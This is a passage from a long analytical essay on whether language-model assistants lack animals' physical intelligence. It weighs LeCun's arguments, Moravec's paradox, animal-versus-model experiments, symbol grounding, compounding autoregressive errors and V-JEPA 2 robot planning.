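Equating synapses with parameters is harder to defend. The linguist Mark Liberman objects on Language Log that a synapse, with the branching cells it connects, is much more complicated than a single parameter. If each synapse is equivalent to ten parameters, the cat has the equivalent of 16 trillion parameters, about nine times GPT-4's reported size, and might be smarter simply because it has more of them. However, some of the blog's readers pointed out that many of a cat's neurons are used for movement, sight and hearing,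 which a text model doesn't have to handle.

Neuron counts don't even rank carnivores sensibly. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found 9.6 billion neurons in a brown bear's brain, nearly eight times as many as in a cat's, but almost all of them were in the cerebellum. The bear's cortex was about nine times as heavy as the cat's but had about as many neurons, so how the two animals compare depends on whether one counts the whole brain or only the cortex. Neither count measures how well a bear solves problems, so the same method probably can't rank a cat against GPT-4.

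LeCun is probably right that size alone doesn't explain the difference between a language model and a cat. But two networks of equal size can differ in their data, training and opportunities to act. Some of those differences may be ordinary engineering problems, so the size comparison gives little support to premise 3, the claim that no further development of assistants will supply what they lack.

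### Moravec's paradox and the argument from evolution

The observation behind these comparisons is decades old. When Patel said it was odd that AI can solve difficult mathematics but lacks the continual learning that all mammals have, Sutton replied "Moravec's paradox". The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

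Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so we do both without conscious effort and hardly notice that they are difficult. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we find it hard because evolution has had little time to improve it. People are therefore poor judges of what will be hard for a machine, because they notice the effort of doing algebra but not the far larger computation needed to pick out a coffee cup on a cluttered table.

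This is a claim about difficulty, and Moravec did not think the difficulty was prohibitive. In the same book, he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. Some tasks that were hard for computers in 1988 have also become easier. Naming the objects in a photograph was once a standard example of a hard task, and assistants now do it routinely.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, drew a stronger conclusion from the same history. The paper dates single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish to about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form to about 2.5 million years ago, which is the last 0.07% of that time. Writing is only about 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense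 its surroundings well enough to survive. He thought those earlier abilities were the hard part, so engineers should start by building simple but complete creatures that cope with the real world, then add further abilities in layers.

His *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) described robots built on this plan. One, Herbert, wandered the laboratory's offices collecting empty drink cans. The title makes a fair point against the AI of the time, because an elephant is plainly intelligent in some sense that a chess program would never reveal.

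### Does "evolved first" mean "must be built first"?

Brooks's argument needs three steps to get from the history of life to advice for engineers. The first is that sensing and moving took longest to evolve, so they are the hardest parts of intelligence. The second is that reasoning depends on them, and the third is that engineers therefore have to build them first.

The first step treats time as a measure of difficulty. But evolution has no goal, so a long delay may only mean that nothing favoured a change. Most of the 3.5 billion years passed before any animal had a nerve cell, and much of what evolved in that time, such as cell chemistry, is something a computer doesn't need. Brooks can fairly answer that the stretch from fish to humans is still some 200 times as long as the history of humans. That is a reason to expect perception and movement to be difficult, but it is weaker evidence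 of how difficult they are for engineers, who can copy a good design from one machine to another overnight.

The second step has a different problem, which is that the pattern among animals may reflect what survival requires rather than what reasoning requires. Every animal that reasons is descended from animals that could move and sense, but an animal that couldn't find food would have left no descendants, however well it reasoned. An assistant runs on electricity from the grid and doesn't have to find food.

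Machines don't always have to develop perception and reaction before reasoning. Mechanical calculators could do long division well before any robot crossed a room, and Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without first learning to walk.

Someone who sides with Brooks could reasonably reply that the people who wrote the training text had bodies, so a language model may be relying on their experience of the world at second hand. That could well be true, and it would preserve the idea that reasoning depends on a foundation of sensing and moving. But anyone who makes this reply has to give up the advice that engineers should build that foundation first, because a machine that can get it from text doesn't need to. The dispute is then about how much of the foundation a machine can get from text.

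iRobot, the company Brooks co-founded, has sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners that react quite well to chair legs and staircases. But after thirty-five years, nobody has added enough layers to a machine of this kind to make it reason like a person. This is only slight evidence against Brooks's approach, because much more money has gone into language models.

### What makes a comparison fair

To find out whether a particular assistant does worse than a cat at a particular task, somebody has to test both, because we can't infer it from arguments about evolution. Psychologists who compare species have learned that such tests easily mislead.

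The most basic requirement for a fair comparison is equal access, which means that each participant can take in the problem and express an answer. A cat would score zero on a written exam about mice because it can't read the questions, so the score wouldn't show what it knows about mice. Similarly, a chatbot's failure to jump onto a fridge shows that it can't jump, but not whether it understands heights and distances, because without legs it would fail either way.

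In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. In one of his examples, researchers create images that look like television static to people but that a computer vision network confidently labels "cheetah". The network had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "static". Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of forced choice in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), and they picked the network's label more often than chance would predict, so part of the apparent gap between human and machine vision came from the rules of the test.

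Firestone suggests three remedies: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. All three can be applied to the cat in the kitchen. A cat with the assistant's limits would see one photograph of the stove every twenty seconds and could act only by pressing buttons, so it would be useless in a fire. An assistant with the cat's advantages would have continuous sight and hearing and a body it had practised using. Under the third remedy, the tester might check only whether each can tell a dangerous pan from a safe one. The cat would show this by keeping away from the dangerous pan, and the assistant by saying which pan was dangerous.

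The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against judging animals by an inflated picture of human abilities, a habit he named "anthropofabulation" in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). For example, a researcher dismisses an ape's success as a simple trick without checking whether people use the same trick. Buckner later applied the warning to neural networks. If an assistant makes a physical blunder, one should ask how often people make it under the same conditions before treating it as proof that the assistant understands nothing.

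Critics of AI can overstate cats' abilities in the same way. LeCun credits cats with understanding the physical world and planning complex actions. In *Domestic Cats (Felis catus) Do Not Show Causal Understanding in a String-Pulling Task*, Whitt, Douglas and colleagues (2009) tested fifteen cats on simple physics. The cats learned to pull a string to get a treat tied to its end. But when they faced two parallel strings, only one with a treat, no cat reliably chose the right one. With crossed strings, one cat consistently chose the wrong one and the others did no better than chance.

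If an assistant failed such a test, people would quickly share screenshots, but failures by cats and assistants both need careful interpretation. Cats hunt by stalking and pouncing, so strings may be a poor way to test them, and their failure doesn't show that they have no grasp of cause and effect. The failure does show that "as smart as a cat" is not one fixed level of physical understanding that an assistant either reaches or misses.

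### Raising chicks and machines in the same room

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "embodied Turing test". In Turing's original test, a machine had to pass for a person in a typed conversation. In the embodied version, an artificial animal has to interact with the physical world as skilfully as the living one. The tasks depend on the species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to leap through trees. The paper, which LeCun co-wrote, argues that human intelligence builds on sensory and motor abilities that most animals share.

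The test does give people a way to check whether a machine is "as good as a squirrel", but it does not test for AGI. A robot squirrel could pass without being able to read, and an assistant with no body would fail however much it knew. The test also does not account for the completely different histories that the animal and the machine start with, a difficulty raised by Karpathy's zebra example.

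Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has dealt with part of that difficulty by controlling what newborn chicks see. The chicks hatch in darkness and then live in a chamber that is bare except for two screens. For the first week, the screens show one virtual object turning through a limited range of views. A chick becomes attached to it, as it normally would to its mother. In the second week, one screen shows the familiar object from a new angle while the other shows a different object. A chick that spends more time near the familiar object has recognised it from the new angle.

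For *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for View-Invariant Object Recognition* (2023), Pak, Lee and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber and raised artificial agents in it. Each agent moved around the chamber, saw it from its own position, and got its rewards from a built-in drive such as curiosity. Like the chicks, the agents came to prefer the object they had grown up with. But almost all the chicks recognised it from new angles, while the agents mostly depended on the views they had seen.

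This comparison is much better than one between cats and chatbots, because the chicks and the agents had nearly the same experience. It still doesn't account for evolution, since a chick hatches with a brain that evolution has shaped, while the agents started with almost nothing.

A second study from the same laboratory makes the result harder to generalise. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network that today's language models also use, on simulated views from inside the chamber. It learned by treating images that came close together in time as related, and it recognised the object from new angles. Its task was easier in that it didn't have to steer a body towards the object. Even so, changing the network and training method was enough to show that machines can learn this from a chick's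 experience, which someone who had read only the first study might have thought impossible.

### Language models in a maze for animals

Neither chick study tested an assistant. The closest test to a comparison of language models with cats uses Animal-AI, a simulated 3D laboratory with tasks taken from animal research. The player is a ball in a square arena 40 units wide and has to collect green and yellow balls, which represent food. Touching a red ball or red zone ends the attempt and loses points, and the score also drops steadily over time. More than 60 teams entered programs in a 2019 competition on tasks they had not seen in advance.

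Those tasks became the Animal-AI Testbed, which has 300 tests with three variants each, or 900 tasks in all. They are arranged in ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. In Level 1, the player has to get the food. Level 2 adds a choice between better and worse rewards, and Level 3 puts walls, ramps and tunnels in the way. By Level 8, the food disappears behind something, and the player has to act on the knowledge that it still exists. Level 10 requires tool use and some understanding of cause and effect.

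Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, connected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to the arena. They used 40 tasks, four from each level, because 59 children aged 6 to 10 had played the same 40 in an earlier study. At each turn, a model received a 512 by 512 pixel picture, its health and its score. It replied with a short script written using three commands. "Go" moved the ball forwards or backwards, "Turn" rotated it by a number of degrees, and "Think" let the model describe the scene and plan. The harness carried out the script and sent the next picture.

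The models managed some tasks in Levels 1 and 2 and had scattered successes in Levels 5, 6 and 8, but otherwise scored close to zero in the later levels. The children did better at every level, and the models never beat the top ten programs from the 2019 competition. Unlike the children, those programs had the advantage of having trained in the arena.

Mecattaf and colleagues then checked whether the models had simply misunderstood the game. The children had watched a two-minute introductory video, so the researchers gave the models a worked example with pictures and repeated the first three levels. The example made little difference overall. GPT-4o improved on Levels 2 and 3, and on Level 3 it reached the lower end of the children's typical range. Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse on the same two levels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got worse on Level 1 but better on Level 2.

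The scores are also less precise than they look. Each model had three tries at four tasks per level, or 12 attempts, so a single success is worth about 8 percentage points. A model that failed all 12 might still have some ability. If *p* is its true chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of 12 failures is (1 − *p*)¹², which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.22. For example, a model with a one in five chance of success would score zero about 7% of the time. Three tries at the same task are hardly independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

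A bigger worry is that the models and the children did not have equal access to the arena. The models saw nothing while a script was running, so a model that turned halfway round could pass the food without seeing it. The children saw the arena continuously and could adjust their movement at every step. The models often lined up almost correctly, narrowly missed the food and had to come back for it. That wasted turns, and Mecattaf and colleagues had capped each attempt at 30 scripts to save money, while the children had only the arena's time limit. The children could also improve over the 40 tasks, whereas the models began each one with no memory of the others.

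All of these differences favour the children, and nobody knows how much of the gap they explain. They matter more in the later levels, where the near-zero scores seem to count most against the models, than in the easiest tasks, where a model could see the food and had only to reach it. A model that can't steer reliably to a visible ball will fail a test of memory for hidden balls whether or not it remembers where the ball went. The researchers acknowledge that the difficulty of controlling the ball may have outweighed the reasoning on some tasks.

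The experiment doesn't test two of the critics' favourite claims, which concern reaction speed and the comparison with cats. The arena stood still while a model wrote its script, so the environment was turn-based and the results don't measure reaction speed. The tasks come from animal research, but the living players in this comparison were schoolchildren, and losing to a ten-year-old at a video game doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than a cat.

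The study is decent evidence that three assistants from 2024 were worse than children at simple physical tasks when they steered using single snapshots and short scripts, but it is poor evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose so fast in 2026. A fairer version would use current models, send pictures during each movement and remove the cap on scripts. It would also follow Firestone's advice and have some adults play with one still picture per script, typing "Turn" and "Go". If the adults also kept rolling past the food, the snapshots would explain much of the assistants' apparent lack of common sense.

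## Whether intelligence must be learned through the senses

Some critics think the way assistants learn predicts how they will do in such tests. They believe a system that gets most of its knowledge from text will always lack something that people and animals learn through their senses. This is a version of premise 1 in which sensing is necessary for becoming intelligent but isn't part of what intelligence means.

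LeCun is the best-known defender of this view. NYU (2026), where he teaches, summarises a January interview in which he warned that the tech industry was heading toward a "dead end" with large language models. He has several arguments for this, some much better than others.

### A four-year-old's data and a language model's

In November 2026, LeCun repeated a calculation about how much data a small child takes in. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), gives the figures. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet, and each token takes about three bytes to store. The text therefore comes to between

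20 trillion × 3 bytes = 0.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes

and

30 trillion × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

Both amounts are roughly 100 terabytes. The news site The Decoder, covering an earlier debate between LeCun and the Google physicist Adam Brown, puts the optic nerve's data rate at 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, the child's total would be ten times the 10¹⁴ bytes given in the same article, so LeCun presumably meant 2 megabytes a second.

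LeCun concludes that nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training on text alone. But the child received only 1.3 to 1.9 times as many bytes as the model, and amounts that close don't show that one kind of data is worse. His conclusion also depends on sight supplying something that intelligence requires and text leaves out. According to IT之家, he thinks text captures a narrow, abstract slice of human knowledge, so a model trained only on words has no solid intuition for physics, causes or space. The byte count isn't evidence for this view, though the view may be true.

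Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A kitchen wall looks almost the same from one second to the next, and video software routinely uses this redundancy to shrink raw footage a hundredfold. If a child's visual input shrank by the same factor, 1.15 terabytes would remain, about as much as 0.4 trillion tokens of text. The real factor is probably smaller, since the retina already compresses the signal somewhat before it reaches the optic nerve. A defender of LeCun could fairly reply that redundancy is useful, because a network can learn to predict the hidden part of a scene only if the visible part gives clues. But that would mean no longer using raw bytes to measure how much there is to learn.

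People blind from birth are a harder problem for the argument. They receive none of those 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, yet they grow up to be lawyers, programmers and mathematicians. Hearing doesn't make up for the missing data, because the two auditory nerves have about 60,000 fibres in total, against roughly 2 million in the optic nerves. At the same rate per fibre, the ears would deliver about 3% as much. Blind children still touch things, move around and talk to people, so their example shows that intelligence can develop without sight, but not that it can develop without any senses.

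The deafblind writer Helen Keller often comes up in this debate. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) that Keller had touch, smell, taste and bodily senses, and was not deaf or blind from birth. He knows of nobody who has lacked every sense from birth, and thinks such a person would very likely never learn to think. Since there is no known case of a human without any senses, human cases can't show whether a machine could do without them.

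LeCun's former team at Meta has shown that plenty of visual data isn't enough either. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on over a million hours of video. This is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the network is far less capable than the child. The child also has a brain shaped by evolution and can choose what to look at and touch, and those advantages may matter more than the amount of visual data.

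Finally, LeCun's conclusion is about learning from text alone, but developers now also train the leading assistants on images, and in some cases on sound and video. He could therefore be wrong about these assistants even if his conclusion about text is correct.

### The dictionary and the octopus

An older argument, made by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), is that a computer that only manipulates symbols cannot learn what they mean. He compared it to someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn the language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every character they look up is defined by more characters. They might eventually learn which characters tend to occur together, but they would never find out that one of them means "horse".

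Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A person who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse". Only a basic vocabulary has to be learned through the senses, and definitions can supply the rest. This helps the case for assistants, because a modest amount of perception might ground a great deal of text. A model that has learned to match pictures with words may have the basic vocabulary it needs.

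*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, contains the best-known modern version of the problem. Two castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a homemade catapult for coconuts, it can reply with praise because B has praised A's ideas before. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out what A should do.

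Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they infer that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, and that a sufficiently sensitive test would reveal that it hadn't.

The bear attack is such a test. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, it produced nonsense, but assistants now give sensible advice about bears. One reason is that language models have trained on the writings of hikers and park rangers, while the octopus had only two castaways to learn from.

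Even if the assistant means nothing by its advice, it can still save A from the bear, so a lack of meaning in this sense does not predict what a system will fail to do. Whether the assistant means anything is an interesting question about language, but answering it does not help much in forecasting AGI. Bender and Koller also restricted their claim to systems that learn from linguistic form alone, so it does not cover an octopus that received photographs along with the messages.

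### Thinking with no senses at all

Chalmers argues that people in this debate merge the claim that a being needs senses to think at all with the claim that it needs senses to think certain thoughts. He rejects the first claim and accepts the second.

Chalmers asks us to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It might be an AI that works out that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. The idea seems coherent, and Chalmers holds that we should accept that anything we can conceive of is possible unless we find a specific reason against it.

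Chalmers then looks for such a reason in several theories of the mind. Some say that concepts consist partly of sensory images, and others that thinking involves the body or the surroundings. Each has a weak version, which applies to some thinking, and a strong version, which applies to all thinking. Only a strong version would rule out a pure thinker, and he finds good support only for the weak ones. For example, the concept of red plausibly involves sight, but the concept of two probably doesn't.

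A pure thinker could therefore do mathematics and logic, think about causes, and consider abstract theories of an outside world. It couldn't fully grasp red, loud or painful, or know what dancing is like, and Chalmers suspects it would miss part of our concept of space. If it could also exchange text with people, it could think about much more, including water and Barack Obama, because the words it received would have a causal history leading back to the real things.

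A being that could only exchange text might know that burning oil should be covered with a lid and why water makes it worse. But it couldn't look at the stove and think "that pan is on fire", because it couldn't see the pan. Chalmers calls this kind of thought a perceptual demonstrative, and a cook needs it all the time. A camera could supply the missing input without changing anything else the being knows.

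Chalmers describes the case as more of a brisk overview than a decisive argument, and doesn't claim that language models can think. The bigger limitation for judging premise 1 is that a pure thinker may be possible even if nobody could ever build one by training on text. LeCun's claim is about learning, so he could accept everything Chalmers says about pure thinkers without changing his mind about language models.

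Chalmers does offer some evidence about learning. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image input on law exams and similar tests, and the two versions scored nearly the same. This isn't very surprising, since sight would help least on exams written in text. He also cites studies by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, who found that models trained only on text organise colours and directions in almost the same way as models that also train on images, so a network can learn from text alone that orange lies between red and yellow.

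### How much of the visible world gets into text

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) later measured this kind of overlap between networks that process text and networks that process images. Each network turns an input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and places similar inputs close together. One test used 1,024 pairs of images and texts. For each pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours of its image in a vision network and the ten nearest neighbours of its text in a text network. They then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Random embeddings would share about 1% of neighbours.

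The best language model tested, with 72 billion parameters, shared 15.4%. That is well above chance but far from complete overlap, so a model can learn some of the structure of the visible world from text. A text network with only 109 million parameters reached 18.4% after being trained to give similar embeddings to different descriptions of the same image, rather than to predict the next token. With 21.6 million training samples, this method matched the overlap that next-token prediction reached with 900 million on the same texts.

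Balestriero and LeCun conclude that next-token prediction is a remarkably inefficient way to learn this structure. Their numbers support that, but the small network had a good deal of indirect help from vision. Although it never received a picture, its texts were captions of web images, and a program that had processed the images wrote two of the three captions for each one. The network also had information about which captions belonged to the same image. Sharing neighbours with a vision network does not show that it could do anything in a kitchen.

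The result is some evidence against the claim that text can't teach a machine about the world. It suggests that text contains quite a lot of information about the world, but that today's main training method extracts it inefficiently. This inefficiency is a serious drawback, but companies can often afford it, and it doesn't make the approach impossible.

### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's next argument doesn't depend on where a model's knowledge comes from. He presented it in 2023 at a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. Because a language model builds each token on the ones before it, engineers call it autoregressive. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and the model can never return, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

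P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the slide, which states the independence assumption. A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces LeCun's thread on the argument. He writes that training can make *e* smaller but can't eliminate the problem, and that a real solution would require abandoning autoregressive generation.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) work through the usual example in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. If each token has a 1% chance of error, a 100-token answer is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 1,000 tokens, a page or two, the chance is 0.004%.

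The same formula looks much more encouraging when *e* is small. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level *s*. If *p* is the chance of getting one step right, the length is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For an even chance, *s* is 0.5:

| Chance of error per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 10,000 steps | Length with an even chance |
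|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | practically zero | 69 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% | 693 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | about 6,930 steps |

If a model makes errors one-tenth as often, it can handle tasks ten times as long. Raising its accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a short test, but lets it do much longer tasks. So even if LeCun's assumptions hold, the formula gives the reliability each step needs for a task of a given length, and sets no permanent limit on that length.

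The assumptions don't hold very well, though. A correct answer can take many forms. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a text can drift away from what the training data would predict and still make sense. Tokens also differ in importance. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If only those 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer carry a 1% risk of error, and the rest are always right, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99⁹⁰, or 40%, instead of 0.004%.

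This helps little in long texts if 9% of tokens remain risky, because 10,000 tokens would include 900 risky ones and the chance of getting them all right would fall to 0.01%. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore suggest that the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text. They admit that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark, so the idea is plausible but not established.

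Errors can also fail to be independent because earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The task needs no planning and almost no knowledge. Most of the models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of the model's earlier answers. The more mistakes they planted, the more new ones the model made, and using a bigger model didn't fix this.

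Models that wrote out reasoning tokens before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes in the record. They also completed far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100 and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Models are also bad at noticing their own mistakes. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably correct an error when it comes from someone else but miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" removed 89% of this blind spot. So the models could often recognise the error but didn't go back to look for it, which is much easier to fix than being unable to recognise it.

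LeCun has conceded part of this: in a 2024 interview, he called the independence of errors a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, thinks the algebra is correct and the open question is whether errors stay independent and unrecoverable when a separate program, called a verifier, checks the model's output.

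A verifier can stop a model's errors from accumulating without making the model itself more accurate. As a rough illustration, if a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, its chance of completing the proof without any checking is 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero. If a verifier catches every wrong step and the model gets 20 independent tries at each, the chance of failing all 20 tries at a given step is about one in a million, so the model completes the whole proof about 99.9% of the time.

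Something like this evidently happened when Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. To formalise a proof is to rewrite it so that a computer can check every step. At just ten tokens a second, the model would have written over a million tokens. Under LeCun's formula, an even chance of success would require fewer than one fatal error in 1.5 million tokens. It is far more likely that the model made many errors and the checker exposed them. Coding agents now often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They get similar help from running their code and reading the error messages, although tests miss some bugs.

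These successes refute the claim that autoregressive models can't produce long, correct work, but they don't show that errors never accumulate. A proof checker can quickly establish with certainty whether a proof is correct, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. In a burning kitchen, there may be no second try, and water can't be taken back once it has been poured. The argument from errors is therefore strongest where a model gets little feedback or can't undo its actions. A camera pointed at the stove is one source of feedback, so on this argument senses matter because they let a system catch its mistakes, whether or not it needed them to become intelligent.

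### Predicting without filling in every pixel

LeCun's remaining objection is that the prediction method used for language does not carry over to video. In the debate with Brown, as The Decoder reports, he said that predicting the next token works for language because the vocabulary is finite, so a model can assign a probability to every option. The next second of a video has infinitely many possible versions, and LeCun said that attempts to predict video pixel by pixel had failed for twenty years. Brown answered that simple rules can produce complex abilities at a large enough scale, as they did in evolution, and that he saw no sign that progress from scaling was running out.

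Some of LeCun's competitors have made progress by generating images anyway. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that takes in text, images, video and 3D data, generates what comes next, and can produce up to a minute of video. World Labs says the model improves with more computing power. It is getting hard to call the whole approach a failure, although a convincing video does not prove that a model understands physics.

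LeCun prefers a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which turns what it observes into an embedding and predicts the embedding of what is hidden or comes next, rather than the pixels. A JEPA should learn to keep the predictable part and drop the rest. In a pan fire, for example, nobody can predict the shape of each flame, but it is enough to predict that the flames will reach the cupboard.

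Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on this principle. They cut each video into small blocks and hid some of them. A network called the encoder turned the visible blocks into embeddings, and a second network, the predictor, used these to guess the embeddings of the hidden blocks. Training adjusted both networks to make the guesses more accurate.

If the encoder gave every block the same embedding, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this, a separate copy of the encoder provides the correct answers. This copy changes only slowly, and training doesn't adjust it directly.

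The finished network was good at following movement. In one test, it had to predict the next action in videos people filmed in their own kitchens, one second before the action began. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7, which means the right action was among its top five predictions about 40% of the time. This is a large improvement on the previous best score of 27.6, but the system still misses the right action more often than not.

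### From predicting to acting

To act, a system has to predict what its actions will change. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, along with a record of each arm's position and grip. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the embedding of the current camera image and a proposed movement, and predicts the embedding of the next image. This makes it a world model in LeCun's sense.

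The robot gets its goal as a picture, for example of a cup in a new place. The system encodes the picture as *z*_g and looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to it. If *z* is the embedding of the current image, *s* the state of the arm and *a* a possible sequence of actions, it tries to minimise

*E*(*a*) = ‖*P*(*a*; *s*, *z*) − *z*_g‖₁,

where *P* is the predicted embedding and the bars stand for the total difference between the two lists of numbers. The planner tries out 800 random candidates in the model, keeps the best, and samples new ones near them. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the first action, takes another picture and plans again.

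The team tested it on robot arms in two labs that hadn't contributed any training data. For comparison, they used Octo, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. They trained Octo further on the same collection of robot recordings. Each success rate below averages ten trials per lab:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
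|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials per task, the difference between 70% and 75% is a single trial, but the differences on the cup tasks are too large to be luck. In one of the labs, the team also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Planning took four minutes per action with Cosmos, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, and the robot never succeeded in picking up and placing an object using Cosmos. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every pixel wastes effort, at least for the 2025 models in the comparison.

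To help the robot move an object, the researchers gave it two intermediate pictures as well as the final goal, and it switched between them on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Even with this help, the robot planned too slowly to handle an emergency such as a pan fire. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, so moving one cup, which required 18 actions, took nearly five minutes of planning.

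V-JEPA 2-AC accumulates errors over longer sequences, which is the problem LeCun sees in language models. Like them, it is autoregressive, because it feeds each prediction back in as input when it predicts several steps ahead. Assran and colleagues, who report the problem, address it by having the system carry out one action and then look again. A coding agent does much the same when it runs its program and reads the result, so if feedback is a fair solution for a JEPA, it is also fair for an assistant.

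The project also shows that JEPAs and assistants can be combined. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model, and the combined model set new records for its size on several tests of questions about videos. If LeCun turns out to be right that predicting embeddings is the best way to learn about the physical world, companies could build such an encoder into their assistants. Assistants with added parts would still be a path to general intelligence.

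### What AMI Labs has shown so far

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now pursues this approach at AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes May preprints from LeCun's circle that supported the theory behind JEPAs but found current models brittle. Michael Rabbat, who leads world models at AMI and worked on V-JEPA 2, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI has explored uses in manufacturing and medicine but isn't discussing products.

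The October paper by Balestriero and LeCun, who both list AMI Labs as an affiliation, is more substantial. Its main theorem is that separate JEPAs for text and images will learn the same embeddings, apart from a rotation, if both learn from matching pairs of observations of the same world. The proof assumes that every observation reveals the full state of the world, which a caption doesn't. It also doesn't cover JEPAs that use a learned predictor to work out the effects of an action, which are the kind LeCun wants for planning. The theorem therefore adds nothing to the evidence from V-JEPA 2 that a JEPA can control a robot.

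According to Brown University, LeCun said there that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it.

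## Testing what an assistant perceives

LeCun's forecast is about machines that nobody has built yet. How well today's assistants perceive images is easier to judge, because anyone can show a model a picture and check its answer. Explaining a wrong answer is harder, because the picture goes through several stages before the model produces a word, and each stage can lose a detail needed for the right answer.

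### How a picture becomes tokens

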